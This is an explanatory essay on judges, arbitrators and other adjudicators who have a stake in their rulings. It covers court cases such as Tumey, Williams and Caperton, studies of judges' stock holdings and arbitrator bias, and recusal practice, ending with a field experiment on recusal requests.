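# Judges with a stake in the outcome: which practices reduce biased rulings, and can AI judges use them?

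## What counts as a stake, and why are interested judges allowed to rule at all?

Judges, arbitrators, referees, journal editors and the people who settle betting markets often have something to gain or lose from their decisions. An adjudicator here is anyone with authority to rule on a dispute or a score. A stake is anything the adjudicator gains or loses from the ruling: money, the success of a side they favour, their reputation, or the standing of their earlier decisions. Lawyers call an adjudicator with a stake "interested". Institutions have tried many remedies, from making interested adjudicators step aside to publishing the reasons for their rulings, and researchers have tested some of them. The problem now extends to large language models, which people use to score other models' work.

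The U.S. Supreme Court considered a judge's plain money stake in *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), a case from the years when alcohol was illegal. Ohio law let the mayor of North College Hill, a village of 1,104 people, try without a jury liquor cases from anywhere in a county of more than half a million. Mayor Pugh convicted a man named Tumey of possessing liquor, fined him $100 and ordered him jailed until he paid. Pugh received $12 in costs for the conviction and would have received nothing for an acquittal. Over about seven months of 1923, these costs brought him $696.35 on top of his salary. The village also took half of every fine. When a majority of its voters petitioned against the arrangement, Pugh answered that he would continue the "Liquor Court" only if the village needed the money.

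The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. Chief Justice Taft wrote that a procedure denies due process if it offers "a possible temptation to the average man as a judge", even if many honourable mayors would resist it. Ohio had argued that Tumey was clearly guilty and had received the minimum fine. Taft thought this irrelevant, since a guilty defendant has the same right to an impartial judge. The minimum fine does suggest that the village's finances had little influence on Pugh's sentence that day, but it doesn't show whether he was influenced to convict by the $12 he earned for a conviction, whatever the fine.

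### The maxim and its limits

*Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (Vermeule, 2012) traces the principle behind the decision, that no one should be judge in their own cause, to the Roman law code of Justinian. Its leading English precedent is Bonham's Case of 1610, in which Chief Justice Coke objected that a college of physicians with power to fine and imprison unlicensed practitioners was both judge and party. Thomas Hobbes argued that an arbitrator who profits from one side's victory has taken a bribe, even if an unavoidable one.

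Vermeule, a Harvard law professor, nonetheless calls the maxim a misleading half-truth. Someone must have the final say, and whoever has it also rules on the limits of their own power. Judges do this if courts can strike down statutes, and legislators do it if courts cannot. Modern governments also depart from the maxim where they could follow it. In 1975 the Supreme Court approved a state medical board that investigated doctors, brought charges against them and then judged the charges, which is close to the arrangement Coke had condemned. Vermeule concludes that a breach of the maxim is not decisive until someone has asked whether it was avoidable and whether avoiding it was worth the drawbacks. The ruling in *Tumey* passes that test easily, because Ohio had other judges whose pay did not depend on convicting.

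### Four kinds of stake

Stakes of the same kind turn up in very different institutions. (A resolver, in the last column, is whoever declares how a prediction market pays out.)

| Stake | Courts | Sport | Journals | Markets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Money | A mayor earns costs only by convicting | An umpire has bet on the match | An editor's journal earns a fee for each accepted paper | A voter on the outcome holds a bet on it |
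| Loyalty to a side | A judge's brother-in-law is a party | A skating judge scores a compatriot | An editor handles a former student's paper | A resolver's friends hold one side of the bet |
| Reputation | A judge once campaigned on the convictions now under attack | A referee wants selection for the final | An editor handles a paper that refutes the editor's own work | A platform would look foolish paying out on an unpopular reading |
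| An earlier ruling | A trial judge hears the appeal | A referee checks their own call on video | An editor hears an appeal against their own rejection | A resolver hears a challenge to their own declared outcome |

Even a financial stake can be hard to define. English justices of the peace were once paid four shillings a day from a fund of fines, but the loser paid a fine whichever side lost, so the wage did not depend on the verdict. In the 1920s, some American states paid minor judges nothing for an acquittal, while Virginia paid half the usual fee, which halved the stake without removing it. In *Dugan v. Ohio* (1928), a year after *Tumey*, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a conviction where the mayor's salary came from a fund that included fines but was the same whether he convicted or acquitted. But in *Ward v. Monroeville* (1972), the Court disqualified a mayor because his court supplied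 a substantial part of the village's income. The money did not have to go to him personally, and the chance of a new trial before another court did not fix the problem.

A judge's stake in his or her reputation or earlier rulings is harder to measure than a financial stake. Ronald Castille, as district attorney of Philadelphia, approved a request to seek the death penalty against Terrance Williams. Nearly three decades later, as chief justice of Pennsylvania, Castille joined the decision that reinstated the sentence. He had told voters that he "sent 45 people to death rows", and the lower court had just found that one of his former subordinates hid evidence in the case. In *Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Castille should have stepped aside, because a judge in that position might be "so psychologically wedded" to the earlier decision that he or she would,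 knowingly or not, avoid appearing to have erred.

Yet judges often continue to hear cases in which they have already ruled. The US Code's *Disqualification of trial judge to hear appeal* (2019) bars federal judges from hearing appeals from cases they tried. Within a single proceeding, though, a judge who has formed a low opinion of the defendant from the evidence usually stays on the case, and Vermeule explains that courts treat that opinion as knowledge the judge needs.

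### A stake is not yet a bias

A stake is a fact about the judge's situation, and bias is the effect it has on the ruling. A judge with a large stake can still rule as someone without one would, or even lean against their own interest to look fair. The appearance of bias is what a reasonable outsider would suspect, and courts have often acted on that appearance alone.

In the King's Bench Division case *Rex v. Sussex Justices* (1923), a deputy clerk retired with the magistrates while they considered their verdict on a defendant named McCarthy. Bar and Bench's *The origins of "Justice must be seen to be done"* recounts that the clerk's law firm was then pursuing McCarthy for damages. Lord Hewart accepted that the magistrates had not consulted the clerk and that the clerk had not mentioned the case, but he quashed the conviction because justice must "manifestly and undoubtedly be seen to be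 done".

American arbitration law took the same approach in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Commonwealth Coatings Corp. v. Continental Casualty Co.* (1968). An arbitrator had earned about $12,000 in consulting fees from one party's side over four or five years, and nobody told the other party. The trial court found him entirely fair, the award was unanimous, and the losing party's lawyer admitted that he probably would not have objected had he known about the fees. The Supreme Court still set the award aside. Three justices dissented, arguing that the statute's phrase "evident partiality" means favouring one side and that the arbitrator had favoured nobody. The disagreement has lasted, and according to SCOTUSblog, a petitioner in the Court's 2023 term asked whether an award must be set aside when the arbitrator "might reasonably be thought biased", or only when a reasonable person "would have to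 conclude" that he was.

A practical reason for the looser test is that nobody can know what an arbitrator is thinking, so a rule that required proof of bias would disqualify almost no one. But the disqualification cases are poor evidence of how often stakes change rulings, because the judges who decided them mostly did not need to find out whether a stake had changed a ruling. The majority in *Williams* remarked that bias is easy to see in others and hard to see in oneself. *The Psychology of Conflicts of Interest in Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016) points out that the justices cited no authority for this, although a good deal of psychological research supports it.

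### When every judge has the same interest

Stepping aside works only if a judge without a stake can take over the case. No such judge was available in the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Will* (1980). Federal judges were due automatic cost-of-living raises, and in four consecutive years Congress passed statutes to stop or reduce them. Thirteen district judges sued on behalf of their colleagues, relying on the clause of the Constitution that forbids Congress to cut a sitting judge's pay. Every federal judge had an interest in the answer, including all nine justices. The trial judge was a recent appointee who fell outside the groups covered by the first suit, but the second suit covered every judge in office in early October 1979, including the trial judge.

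Chief Justice Burger's opinion relied on the rule of necessity, the doctrine that an interested judge may rule when every available judge has the same interest. Its earliest recorded use was in 1430, when the Chancellor of Oxford sat in a case to which he was a party because the law provided no substitute. *The Rule of Necessity* (Bayer, 2007) quotes a later court's summary of the doctrine as "where all are disqualified, none are disqualified." Burger reasoned that Congress, in writing the disqualification statute, had assumed a replacement would be available. Without one, disqualifying every judge would deny the litigants a court and leave the public without an answer.

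The justices then ruled for the judges in two of the four years. They held that a raise counted as pay once it took effect, so Congress could cancel it only before then. In 1976 the President signed the statute on October 1, the day a 4.8 percent raise took effect, and the judges won. In 1978 the President signed on September 30, one day before a 5.5 percent raise, and they lost. The trial judge had found for the judges in all four years, so justices who simply wanted the money could have affirmed. This is only mildly reassuring, because there was no disinterested federal court whose answer could be compared with theirs.

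Vermeule doubts that the necessity was real. Federal courts decline to hear cases under many doctrines, so their duty to decide is hardly absolute, and a right to a forum looks odd when the forum is biased toward the people claiming it. He finds an argument from judicial independence plausible. If judges could not enforce the protection of their own pay, legislators could use pay to punish them. On that view, some self-interest among judges is acceptable because it prevents a worse influence on them.

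Outside the courts, strict necessity is rare, and people tolerate interested adjudicators for more ordinary reasons. One is that experts in a field tend to have ties in it. One arbitrator in *Commonwealth Coatings* was an engineer who had worked for most of the contractors in Puerto Rico, and Justice White, concurring, saw no reason to disqualify "the best informed and most capable potential arbitrators" automatically. Another reason is that the parties want a say in who decides. In that case each side had picked one arbitrator and those two had picked the third, and White wanted the parties to judge an arbitrator's ties for themselves, once they knew of them.

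Cost is another reason to allow interested judges. In the early rounds of local tennis tournaments, players call the balls on their own side of the net because referees for every match would be too expensive. The threat of retaliation for bad calls keeps both players fairly honest at first, but Vermeule expects it to weaken late in a match, when few chances to retaliate remain. Prediction-market platforms also want to avoid the blame they would get from losing bettors if they declared the winners of their own markets, so some hand disputes to token holders, who may have bets of their own.

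### The remedies

Recusal means stepping aside from a case because of a stake or the appearance of one. American statutes require it of federal judges, who usually decide for themselves whether the requirement applies. Disclosure means telling the parties or the public about the stake but still ruling. Blinding hides facts that would show the adjudicator which ruling serves the stake, as when a journal removes authors' names from a manuscript. Precommitment fixes the criteria, evidence or procedure before the adjudicator knows which side they favour. Public reasons are a published explanation of the ruling that others can check against the rules and the evidence. Monitoring means that someone else regularly checks an adjudicator's rulings, often against those of colleagues. Penalties mean that the adjudicator loses money, rank or future work when someone judges a ruling wrong. Review lets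 another person or body overturn the ruling.

Only recusal removes the stake from the decision. Blinding leaves the stake in place but hides what the judge would need to know to serve it, while penalties give the judge a second stake that opposes the first. Disclosure by itself changes neither the stake nor the judge's ability to serve it, so any benefit must come from how people react to the disclosure. A formal remedy can also offer little protection. Tumey had a right of review, but a higher court could reject the mayor's view of the evidence only if the verdict was so plainly unsupported as to suggest a mistake, bias or wilful neglect of duty.

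### Measuring bias without an answer key

Most rulings have no known right answer to check them against. A skating routine has no true score, for example, and there is no list of papers that deserved publication. Researchers therefore compare rulings with other rulings, and the reliability of the comparison depends on which rulings they use as the benchmark.

When a court assigns cases at random, judges with and without a stake get the same mix of cases over time, provided there are enough cases. If judges with a stake convict 70 percent of defendants and the others convict 60 percent, the ten-point difference comes from the judges rather than the defendants. But the stakes themselves aren't assigned at random. A judge who owns company shares may have favoured companies before buying any, so it may be wrong to attribute the whole difference to the shares, as this method does. The method also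 can't detect bias that all the judges share.

Panels allow a closer comparison because several people judge the same performance at the same time. Suppose a judge gives a compatriot 9.2 and the rest of the panel averages 8.9. If that judge usually marks 0.1 above the panel, the remaining 0.2 is the estimate of favouritism. The estimate will be too small if the other judges have traded favours and inflated their own marks, and too large if they have lowered their marks to compensate. The judge may also have given the higher mark because they know the athlete's work better than the others do, and not out of favouritism.

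Before-and-after studies compare rulings made before and after a change in the stake or the rules. If Ohio had moved its mayors from fees to salaries, a researcher could have measured the change in conviction rates and subtracted any change over the same period in places that kept the old system. This assumes that conviction rates in both sets of places would otherwise have changed by the same amount. It also assumes that the courts kept getting the same kinds of case, which might not have been true in North College Hill. Detectives there earned 15 percent of each fine, and a reform that cut their pay along with the mayor's would have changed whom they arrested.

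An experiment avoids most of these problems by giving people identical case files and randomly varying only the stake. If the rulings differ by more than chance would produce, the stake caused the difference. But experiments are less realistic, because volunteers who stand to gain a few dollars from an invented dispute may behave better or worse than a judge whose career is at risk, and they generally know they are being studied.

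## How much does a stake change rulings, and do judges notice?

Researchers who compare adjudicators with and without a stake have mostly found differences of about 2 to 20 percentage points in their rulings. Experiments also suggest that adjudicators seldom notice the effect, because a stake can change what they believe as well as what they are willing to say.

### Judges who own shares

US federal judges must by law step aside if they own stock in a company that is a party to the case, but ABA Journal's *131 federal judges oversaw cases involving companies* reports that many did not. They can usually stay on the case if they own stock in the company's competitors, even though the ruling may also affect the value of that stock. Knill, Kindelsperger and Ovtchinnikov (2021), in *Stock Ownership of Federal Judges and its Impact on Corporations*, compared US district judges who owned such "peer"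 stock with judges who did not.

A judge with peer stock was less likely to rule for the plaintiff when the company was the defendant, and the plaintiff received less money. When the company was the plaintiff, it was more likely to win before such a judge and received more money. Knill and colleagues also linked peer stock to shorter proceedings.

The comparison depends on courts assigning cases to judges at random. In *Early Career Citations Capture Judicial Idiosyncrasies and Predict Judgments*, Mahari and Lera (2024) examined 112,312 civil suits in the same courts and found that assignment is random.

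But judges choose their own shares, and Mahari and Lera also found that facts from judges' biographies and citations from early in their careers both predict their decisions. The most confident predictions from citations were right more than 65 percent of the time on test cases where guessing would be right half the time. Judges evidently differ in lasting ways unrelated to the case before them, and those differences may also influence which shares they buy.

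Knill and colleagues tried several ways to address this problem. The reversal between defendants and plaintiffs rules out a simple dislike of plaintiffs, but a judge who likes companies would produce it too. A better check separates cases in which a company's win should help its rivals from cases in which it should hurt them. A manufacturer that defeats a safety rule also frees its competitors from it, while one that wins a patent suit may take their customers. A judge who simply likes companies would favour the manufacturer in both cases, but a judge protecting a portfolio would not. Knill and colleagues also isolated large holdings, looked at reversals on appeal, and rejected the idea that judges who invest rule differently because they know the industry better. These checks make the judges' general outlook a less likely explanation but don't rule it out.

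Not every financial experience affects a judge's rulings. Nguyen, Raghunandan and Scherf (2025), in *How Does Judges' Personal Exposure to Financial Fraud Affect White‐Collar Sentencing?*, tested whether federal judges who had owned shares in a company that committed fraud treated white-collar defendants from other companies more harshly. They published their methods before they had results, which kept them from picking the analysis that gave the most striking answer. They found minimal evidence of any effect, either on the rulings or on pretrial motions, except perhaps after the most serious frauds. However, these judges had no stake in the usual sense, because a harsh sentence for an unrelated defendant would not have recovered their money.

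### The justices' investments

Peterson, Giallouri and Menounou (2021), in *The Personal Finances of United States Supreme Court Justices*, found that justices are more likely to vote for a business when they have invested in industries that the case affects. *Homines Economici* (Giallouri, Menounou and Peterson, 2016), an earlier conference version, gives detailed figures. It covers more than 150 cases from 2002 to 2013 in which a business faced an opponent that was not a business, over matters such as regulation and labour relations. The researchers sorted the shares listed in the justices' financial disclosure forms into 14 industries.

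The resulting sample had 1,056 votes, each with two measures of the justice's stake: the value of the justice's holdings in the industry of the business before the Court, and the value of holdings in industries whose members had filed briefs supporting that business. After adjustment for ideology, the appointing president's party, total wealth and the year, a justice with no holdings in either group had a 56.7 percent chance of voting for the business, compared with 70.1 percent for a justice with $150,000 in each. No justice in the sample stepped aside because of investments in the industry.

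The 13-point gap is large, but the evidence for it is weak. Giallouri and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction and so make it easier to reach significance. Under the more common two-tailed test, the result for the first measure would not be significant at the 5 percent level, and the result for the second would be right at the threshold. Also, only thirteen justices served on the Court in those years, so a few with unusual portfolios could have produced much of the pattern.

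Greed also explains this result poorly. The model uses the logarithm of each holding, so the first dollars count most. Under the same coefficients, a justice with only $1,000 in each category has a chance of about 65 percent, and the rise to that level is more than half of the total increase. No ruling could change the value of $1,000 in shares by enough to tempt a Supreme Court justice. The large effect of small holdings is partly a product of the formula, but it suggests that the estimate mostly compares justices who own shares in an industry with justices who don't, and the two groups may differ in other ways.

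Some justices had a financial interest in ruling against the business because they had money in industries that had filed briefs against it. Giallouri and colleagues found that these justices did not vote against the business more often, and suggested that justices' self-interest has practical or ethical limits. The result could equally mean that money was not the cause of the justices' votes, but the estimate is too imprecise to tell.

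The 2016 model adjusts only for the year, so differences between cases can still affect the result. A stronger design would compare investors and non-investors who heard the same case, which is possible because all nine justices consider the same facts in nearly every case.

### Old schools and appointing parties

Loyalty can also affect outcomes. Liu and Zhang, in *Alumni relationships and judicial bias*, studied medical malpractice suits in Florida, where courts assign judges at random. A plaintiff whose lawyer had attended the judge's law school was about 2 percentage points more likely to recover money. The effect was stronger when the judge and the lawyer were far apart in age. People who studied together are usually close in age, so friendship between former classmates probably doesn't explain the effect.

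Arbitrators often have a closer tie to one side, because each party usually names one member of a three-person tribunal, and that member may hope for more work from the same source. Awards from real cases can't show how much this matters, because parties also look for arbitrators who already lean their way. In Wolters Kluwer's *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators*, law professor Sergio Puig distinguishes the selection effect of a party choosing someone sympathetic from the affiliation effect of the appointment itself.

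Puig and Strezhnev (2017), in *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*, used fictional appointments to isolate the effect of being appointed by one of the parties. They gave professional arbitrators a short description of a dispute and asked how the parties should divide the costs of the arbitration. They randomly chose which arbitrators to tell that a party had appointed them and which to leave unaware of who had made the appointment. In Puig's summary of the results from 266 participants, arbitrators who thought a party had appointed them were roughly 20 percentage points more likely to make the other party pay.

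The experiment measured the tilt against the blind group, so hiding the appointment removed all of it within the experiment. Hiding it would probably do less in practice, because a party could still choose someone whose published views suited its case. Florence Jaeger, a reader who commented on Puig's summary, also expected arbitrators to work out who had appointed them once the legal arguments began.

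A second experiment, reported in *Inside the Arbitrator's Mind* (Franck, van Aaken and colleagues, 2017), found no such bias. The researchers gave arbitrators at an international conference a dispute over a mining contract. In one version, an investor had paid a state $380 million for a site that both believed held gold, but it held nearly worthless iron pyrite. In the other, the investor had paid $1 million for a site that both believed held pyrite, but it held gold worth $500 million. The side that lost out on the deal wanted to cancel the contract, and the arbitrators were told that a legal rule allowed this when both parties had made a basic mistake.

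| Who wanted to cancel | Cancelled, when appointed by that side | Cancelled, when appointed by the other side | Cancelled, when appointed by a neutral institution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investor | 42 of 47 (89%) | 42 of 44 (95%) | 43 of 45 (96%) |
| State | 36 of 39 (92%) | 29 of 36 (81%) | 39 of 46 (85%) |

The state's appointees favoured the state, but the investor's appointees were slightly less willing than the others to help the investor. Overall, about 90 percent of arbitrators cancelled the contract, whoever had appointed them. Franck and colleagues warned against reading this as proof that appointments have no effect, because they had 257 answers and calculated that a reliable test would need 1,029.

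They also suggested that the two experiments had different results because an affiliation may have little influence when the rules are clear. The mining case came with a rule that pointed to one answer, whereas the division of costs is largely up to the arbitrator. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments differed in other ways too, and nobody has varied the clarity of the rule while keeping the rest of the case file the same.

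Franck and colleagues also criticised Puig and Strezhnev's experiment, arguing that it failed to separate bias from custom. In real cases, winning investors usually recover their costs and winning states usually don't. Random assignment addresses much of that objection, since the arbitrators in both groups presumably knew the same custom.

### How an honest judge can be biased

Puig and Strezhnev's participants had no prospect of being hired by an invented company, so being appointed seems to have changed how they saw the dispute. A real arbitrator who favours the appointing party might also be calculating that it will hire him or her again.

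The best evidence for how this happens comes from experiments on bargaining. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) used the file of a real Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. Pairs of students played the two sides and tried to settle, and delay cost them both money. Before bargaining, each student privately predicted what a real judge had awarded, with a small bonus for a close guess.

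Half the pairs learned which side they were on before they read the file, and half learned it afterwards. On average, the plaintiffs' predictions exceeded the defendants' by about $18,600 in the first group and about $6,900 in the second. In the first group, 28 percent of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6 percent in the second.

All the students read the same testimony and ended up with the same incentives, so the difference must come from what happened while they read. Students who already know their role hope for a particular conclusion while reading, so they accept helpful testimony and look for flaws in unhelpful testimony. By the end, the helpful evidence looks stronger to them, and they make an honest estimate from a distorted picture of the case. In an earlier experiment with the same lawsuit, Loewenstein, Babcock and colleagues asked students to rate both sides' arguments impartially,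 and the students rated their own side's arguments as more important. Plaintiffs in that experiment also put a fair settlement about $17,700 higher than defendants did.

The students appear to have believed their predictions. Their guesses were private and a close guess earned a bonus, so a plaintiff who expected a low award had no reason to write down a high one.

These students were playing litigants, whose job is to take a side. *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested a role closer to a judge's. Participants valued a fictional company on behalf of its buyer or seller, and some of them played auditors, who are supposed to be objective. The auditors' public valuations favored their clients. Their private valuations did too, even though they were paid to make these accurate, which suggests they weren't merely telling clients what they wanted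 to hear.

A judge with a stake usually knows about it before opening the file, like the students who learned their role first. The judge can weigh every argument, reach a conclusion in good faith and still be wrong in a predictable direction. An oath or an appeal to conscience doesn't correct this error, because the judge already believes the ruling is right. The experiments also suggest that a judge who discovers a stake only after forming a view of the evidence is less likely to be biased by it.

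### Why judges don't notice

The Supreme Court majority in *Williams* said, without citing authority, that people see bias in others more easily than in themselves. Pronin, Lin and Ross had already tested this idea in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002). They described various biases to Stanford students, airport travellers and others, and asked how much each bias affected them and other people. The participants thought they were less susceptible than the average American, their classmates or their fellow travellers.

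In a follow-up, Pronin and colleagues asked students to rate themselves on various qualities, and most put themselves above average. Most of the students insisted that their ratings were accurate even after the researchers explained that people tend to rate themselves above average. One reason may be that people check themselves for bias by examining their own thoughts, where they find reasons for their conclusion but no sign that they wanted to reach it. They judge other people's bias by whose interests the conclusion serves.

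Sitting adjudicators also tend to rate themselves above their peers. Franck and colleagues asked 124 of the arbitrators at the conference to rank themselves against the others there on "making accurate and impartial decisions". About 44 percent put themselves in the top quarter and another 41 percent in the second, so nearly 85 percent thought they were better than the median. In an earlier survey of administrative law judges, who decide disputes inside American government agencies, 35 of 36 rated themselves above the median. Of another 155 American judges, 88 percent believed that higher courts reversed them less often than the median judge.

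At most half of a group can be above its own median, so many of these answers were wrong. The surveys show that adjudicators' confidence in their own fairness is poor evidence of it, but they don't show that the people who gave these answers ruled unfairly. The question to the arbitrators also mixed accuracy with impartiality.

Warning people about self-serving bias doesn't seem to reduce it much. In another experiment with the motorcycle lawsuit, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) had students read about the bias before they bargained. These students became better at anticipating the other side's bias but stayed just as biased themselves. When the researchers instead asked students to list the weaknesses in their own case, the gap between the two sides' predictions shrank sharply, and only 4 percent of pairs failed to settle, compared with 35 percent without the instruction.

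### Do the results hold outside the laboratory?

Many of the volunteers in these experiments were students, but professional training doesn't remove the effect. Puig and Strezhnev's participants were working arbitrators. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes a test in which 139 professional auditors assessed ambiguous company accounts. Those who imagined that the company had hired them were on average 30 percent more likely to approve its accounts than those who imagined working for an outside firm that did business with it.

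The small stakes in these experiments are a harder problem. An invented appointment is worth nothing, so the bias might grow when an appointment brings real fees. But the rewards for accuracy were also small, and a judge who fears a public reversal may read the file more carefully than a student who hopes for an extra dollar. That care should reduce careless errors, but it should help less if the judge uses it to find better arguments for the conclusion he or she already prefers.

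The experiments were also much shorter than real cases. In *Reconceptualizing the Party-Appointed Arbitrator and the Meaning of Impartiality*, Rogers (2023) quotes Franck's remark that answering a survey for half an hour differs from "living through a case for two to three years". Rogers adds that other pressures may offset an arbitrator's pull toward the party that appointed them, such as sympathy for the weaker side or fear that dissenting will harm their career.

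Rogers also points out that real tribunals often agree. When party-appointed arbitrators dissent in disputes between investors and states, they almost always favour the side that appointed them, but between 78 and 84 percent of awards in the main samples were unanimous. If these arbitrators were mere partisans, one might expect the loser's appointee to dissent every time. The unanimity rate is fair evidence against that view, but weaker evidence against a moderate bias, because an appointee who can't win the case may agree to sign in return for lower damages, and someone reading the award would see only that all three arbitrators signed it.

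The court studies avoid the problem of artificial stakes because the judges really owned the shares and had attended the schools. Studies of sports judges, who favour athletes from their own country in front of large audiences, avoid it too. But the gap between the 2-point effect in Florida and the 20-point effect among arbitrators doesn't show how much larger effects are in experiments, because the arbitrators also had more control over the outcome. An arbitrator in an experiment divides the costs alone, whereas a malpractice claim also depends on medical evidence, settlement talks and sometimes a jury.

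Puig and Strezhnev measured individuals, too, and Puig acknowledges that the experiment can't show what a whole tribunal would do. If each side's appointee favors that side by a similar amount, the two biases may cancel out and leave the decision to the third member. That can't happen when a district judge who owns shares in the defendant's industry decides alone.

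## Does recusal work when judges decide for themselves whether to step aside?

A federal district judge usually decides cases alone, so American law tries to remove a judge with a stake before the case starts. Section 455 of title 28 of the US Code does this with a flat ban and a much vaguer standard. Under the ban, judges must step aside if they, their spouse or a minor child living with them have a financial interest in a party. The official text on govinfo defines this as ownership "however small", but exempts shares held through a mutual fund unless the judge helps to manage it. Congress gave the section roughly its present form in 1974. Rakestraw, the Justice Department official who recommended the bill to the White House, noted that judges would have to keep track of their family's holdings and that the parties could not waive the listed grounds.

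The vaguer standard covers everything the list leaves out. It tells judges to step aside whenever their "impartiality might reasonably be questioned".

The ban is easy to apply, but it doesn't match the size of a judge's stake very well. ABA Journal's *To recuse or not* describes Carl Barbier, a federal judge in Louisiana who owned bonds in Halliburton and Transocean when lawsuits over the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill reached him. He sold the bonds and stayed on the case. An appeals court allowed this because a bondholder lends money to a company and doesn't own any part of it. A single share in either company would have disqualified him. The ban also doesn't cover options to buy a company's shares, although their value depends directly on how the company does.

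The judge whose impartiality is in doubt normally applies both tests. A listed stock leaves little to decide, but the vaguer standard requires judges to imagine how they look to a reasonable outsider, and most people are poor at seeing their own bias. Litigants can appeal a refusal to step aside, but they usually lose. Buhai (2011) surveyed such appeals in the federal courts from 1980 to 2007 and found large differences between regions. Higher courts reversed between 0.8 and 19.2 percent of refusals, depending on the reason for the challenge.

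Nobody reviews Supreme Court justices' decisions about whether to recuse themselves, and the justices rarely explain them. Between 1946 and 2010, justices sat out about 2.1 percent of cases on average, according to *Deciding Not to Decide* (2014). The study links recusal to reasons that the statute recognises, such as business interests before the Court or a justice's earlier work as Solicitor General, the government's lawyer there. But justices were less likely to step aside when the vote was likely to be close or when taking part would advance their policy goals. A close vote is also when an absence is most likely to leave the Court tied, so a sense of duty may explain part of this pattern, though the influence of policy goals is harder to excuse.

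### Campaign money and *Caperton*

Most American states elect at least some of their judges, and the winners often hear cases brought by their campaign donors. The best-known example is *Caperton v. A.T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009). A West Virginia jury had ordered Massey to pay Hugh Caperton and his companies $50 million. Before the appeal reached the state's supreme court, Massey's chief executive spent about $3 million to help the lawyer Brent Benjamin win a seat on it. Caperton asked Benjamin three times to step aside. Benjamin refused each time, saying he could be impartial, and then joined a 3–2 majority that threw out the verdict.

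The U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 that the Constitution's guarantee of due process required Benjamin to step aside. The majority concluded that the spending created a serious risk of bias, because it was large compared with all other spending in the race and came when the appeal was already expected. As in *Tumey*, the majority didn't find that he had actually been biased. Chief Justice Roberts objected in dissent that a test based on the "probability of bias" was too vague to apply and would encourage unfounded accusations against judges.

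The ruling was too narrow to cause the flood of challenges he feared. In a book excerpt published by Emory Law, two campaign finance scholars approve of the decision but conclude that it has made little practical difference, because the Court tied it so closely to extreme facts. In most states, judges still decide for themselves whether to step aside over an ordinary donation of a few hundred dollars.

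### How often judges break the stock rule

The ban on hearing a case while owning a party's stock should be the easiest part of the law to obey. *Judges Breaking the Law* (Johnson and Parton, 2021) counted 75 federal judges who took part in more than 200 cases between 2009 and 2012 despite owning stock in a litigant.

In a larger count in 2021, The Wall Street Journal compared the stocks that about 700 federal judges listed on their financial disclosure forms for 2010 through 2018 with the parties in civil cases. According to ABA Journal, the reporters found that 131 judges had heard 685 cases involving companies in which they or their families owned stock. Rodney Gilstrap, a Texas judge, heard 138 of those cases. According to WisBlawg (2021), a law library's blog, about two-thirds of district judges reported owning individual stocks, and nearly one in five of those judges had heard at least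 one case involving a company whose stock they owned.

The federal courts' administrators replied that 685 cases were less than 0.03% of the 2.5 million civil cases filed over the period. That percentage is a poor measure of compliance because in most of those cases the judge owned no stock in a party and so had no stock conflict. A better measure would divide the violations by all the cases in which the judge owned stock in a party, including those where the judge properly stepped aside.

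Many of the violations look like carelessness. Some judges blamed clerks or misspellings in their conflict lists, while others wrongly thought the rule didn't apply to accounts run by a money manager. Judge Julia Smith Gibbons, who wrote an opinion in favour of Ford after her husband's financial adviser bought Ford stock for his retirement account, said she had misunderstood the rule.

The newspaper also reported that about two-thirds of the rulings on contested motions favoured the judge's financial interest, according to The Hill's *131 federal judges failed to recuse themselves from cases*. (ABA Journal gives the figure as two-thirds of the judges, a different statistic that would count Gilstrap the same as a judge with one case.) Neither version can show bias without a comparison to judges who owned no shares, because large companies have good lawyers and many of the claims against them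 are weak. If judges without shares also rule for such companies two-thirds of the time, the shares made no difference, whereas a rate of only half would leave a gap of about 17 points to explain. Judges who had forgotten about their shares, or never knew of them, could not have ruled to protect them. Studies that compare owners with non-owners give better evidence of how shares affect rulings.

Judges face few consequences when they fail to step aside as required. After the newspaper contacted them, 56 judges said they would notify the parties in 329 lawsuits, and new judges might then have reopened those cases. But in 2022 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let a ruling stand even though the trial judge should have stepped aside. Bruce Green, a law professor quoted in Above the Law's *Sure This Federal Judge Was Supposed to Recuse Herself* (2022), thought the court published its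 otherwise routine opinion to send a message to other litigants hoping to undo old rulings.

Lawyers could check whether judges follow the rule, but they have reasons not to. In early 2022, the most recent holdings that a litigant could look up were from 2020, and the judge learned the name of anyone who asked to see them. Johnson therefore proposed requiring lawyers to certify at the start of every case that they had checked the judge's disclosures. Because the check would be compulsory, a judge would have little reason to resent a lawyer for doing it.

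### Asking judges to step aside

The stock violations involve a clear rule that judges sometimes overlook. Researchers ran a randomized experiment on real cases in Wisconsin and in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, to find out what judges do when they have discretion and someone points out the conflict. Thorley (2019) gives the fullest account in *Essays on Courts, Randomization, and Experiments*; Krasno, Green and colleagues (2021) reported the Wisconsin part separately in *Campaign Donations, Judicial Recusal, and Disclosure*.

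Each week, the researchers matched campaign finance records against new court filings to find civil cases in which a lawyer had given at least $200 to the judge's campaign. They left out criminal cases, small claims and other matters where a letter might do harm or seem absurd, and they chose cases in which the judge had done little so far. They randomly assigned some cases to receive a letter and others to a control group. In the letter, the "Judicial Integrity Project" at a Fordham University research centre named the case, the lawyer and the donation amount, and respectfully asked the judge to step aside. Neither the judges nor the lawyers knew they were in an experiment.

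Wisconsin's rules left the recusal request to the judge's discretion. Under those rules, a lawful contribution does not by itself require recusal, but judges should disclose anything the parties might consider relevant to recusal, even if the judge sees no real ground for stepping aside. The donations in the Wisconsin cases ranged from $200 to $1,000.

The results below are weighted averages, because some cases had a better chance than others of being picked for a letter.

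| Outcome | Wisconsin, no letter (32 cases) | Wisconsin, letter (28 cases) | Harris County, no letter (53 cases) | Harris County, letter (17 cases) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge stepped aside | 3.2% | 3.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Judge disclosed the donation | 0% | 31.9% | 0% | 3.4% |
| Case moved to another judge for other reasons | 16.1% | 11.4% | 0% | 0% |
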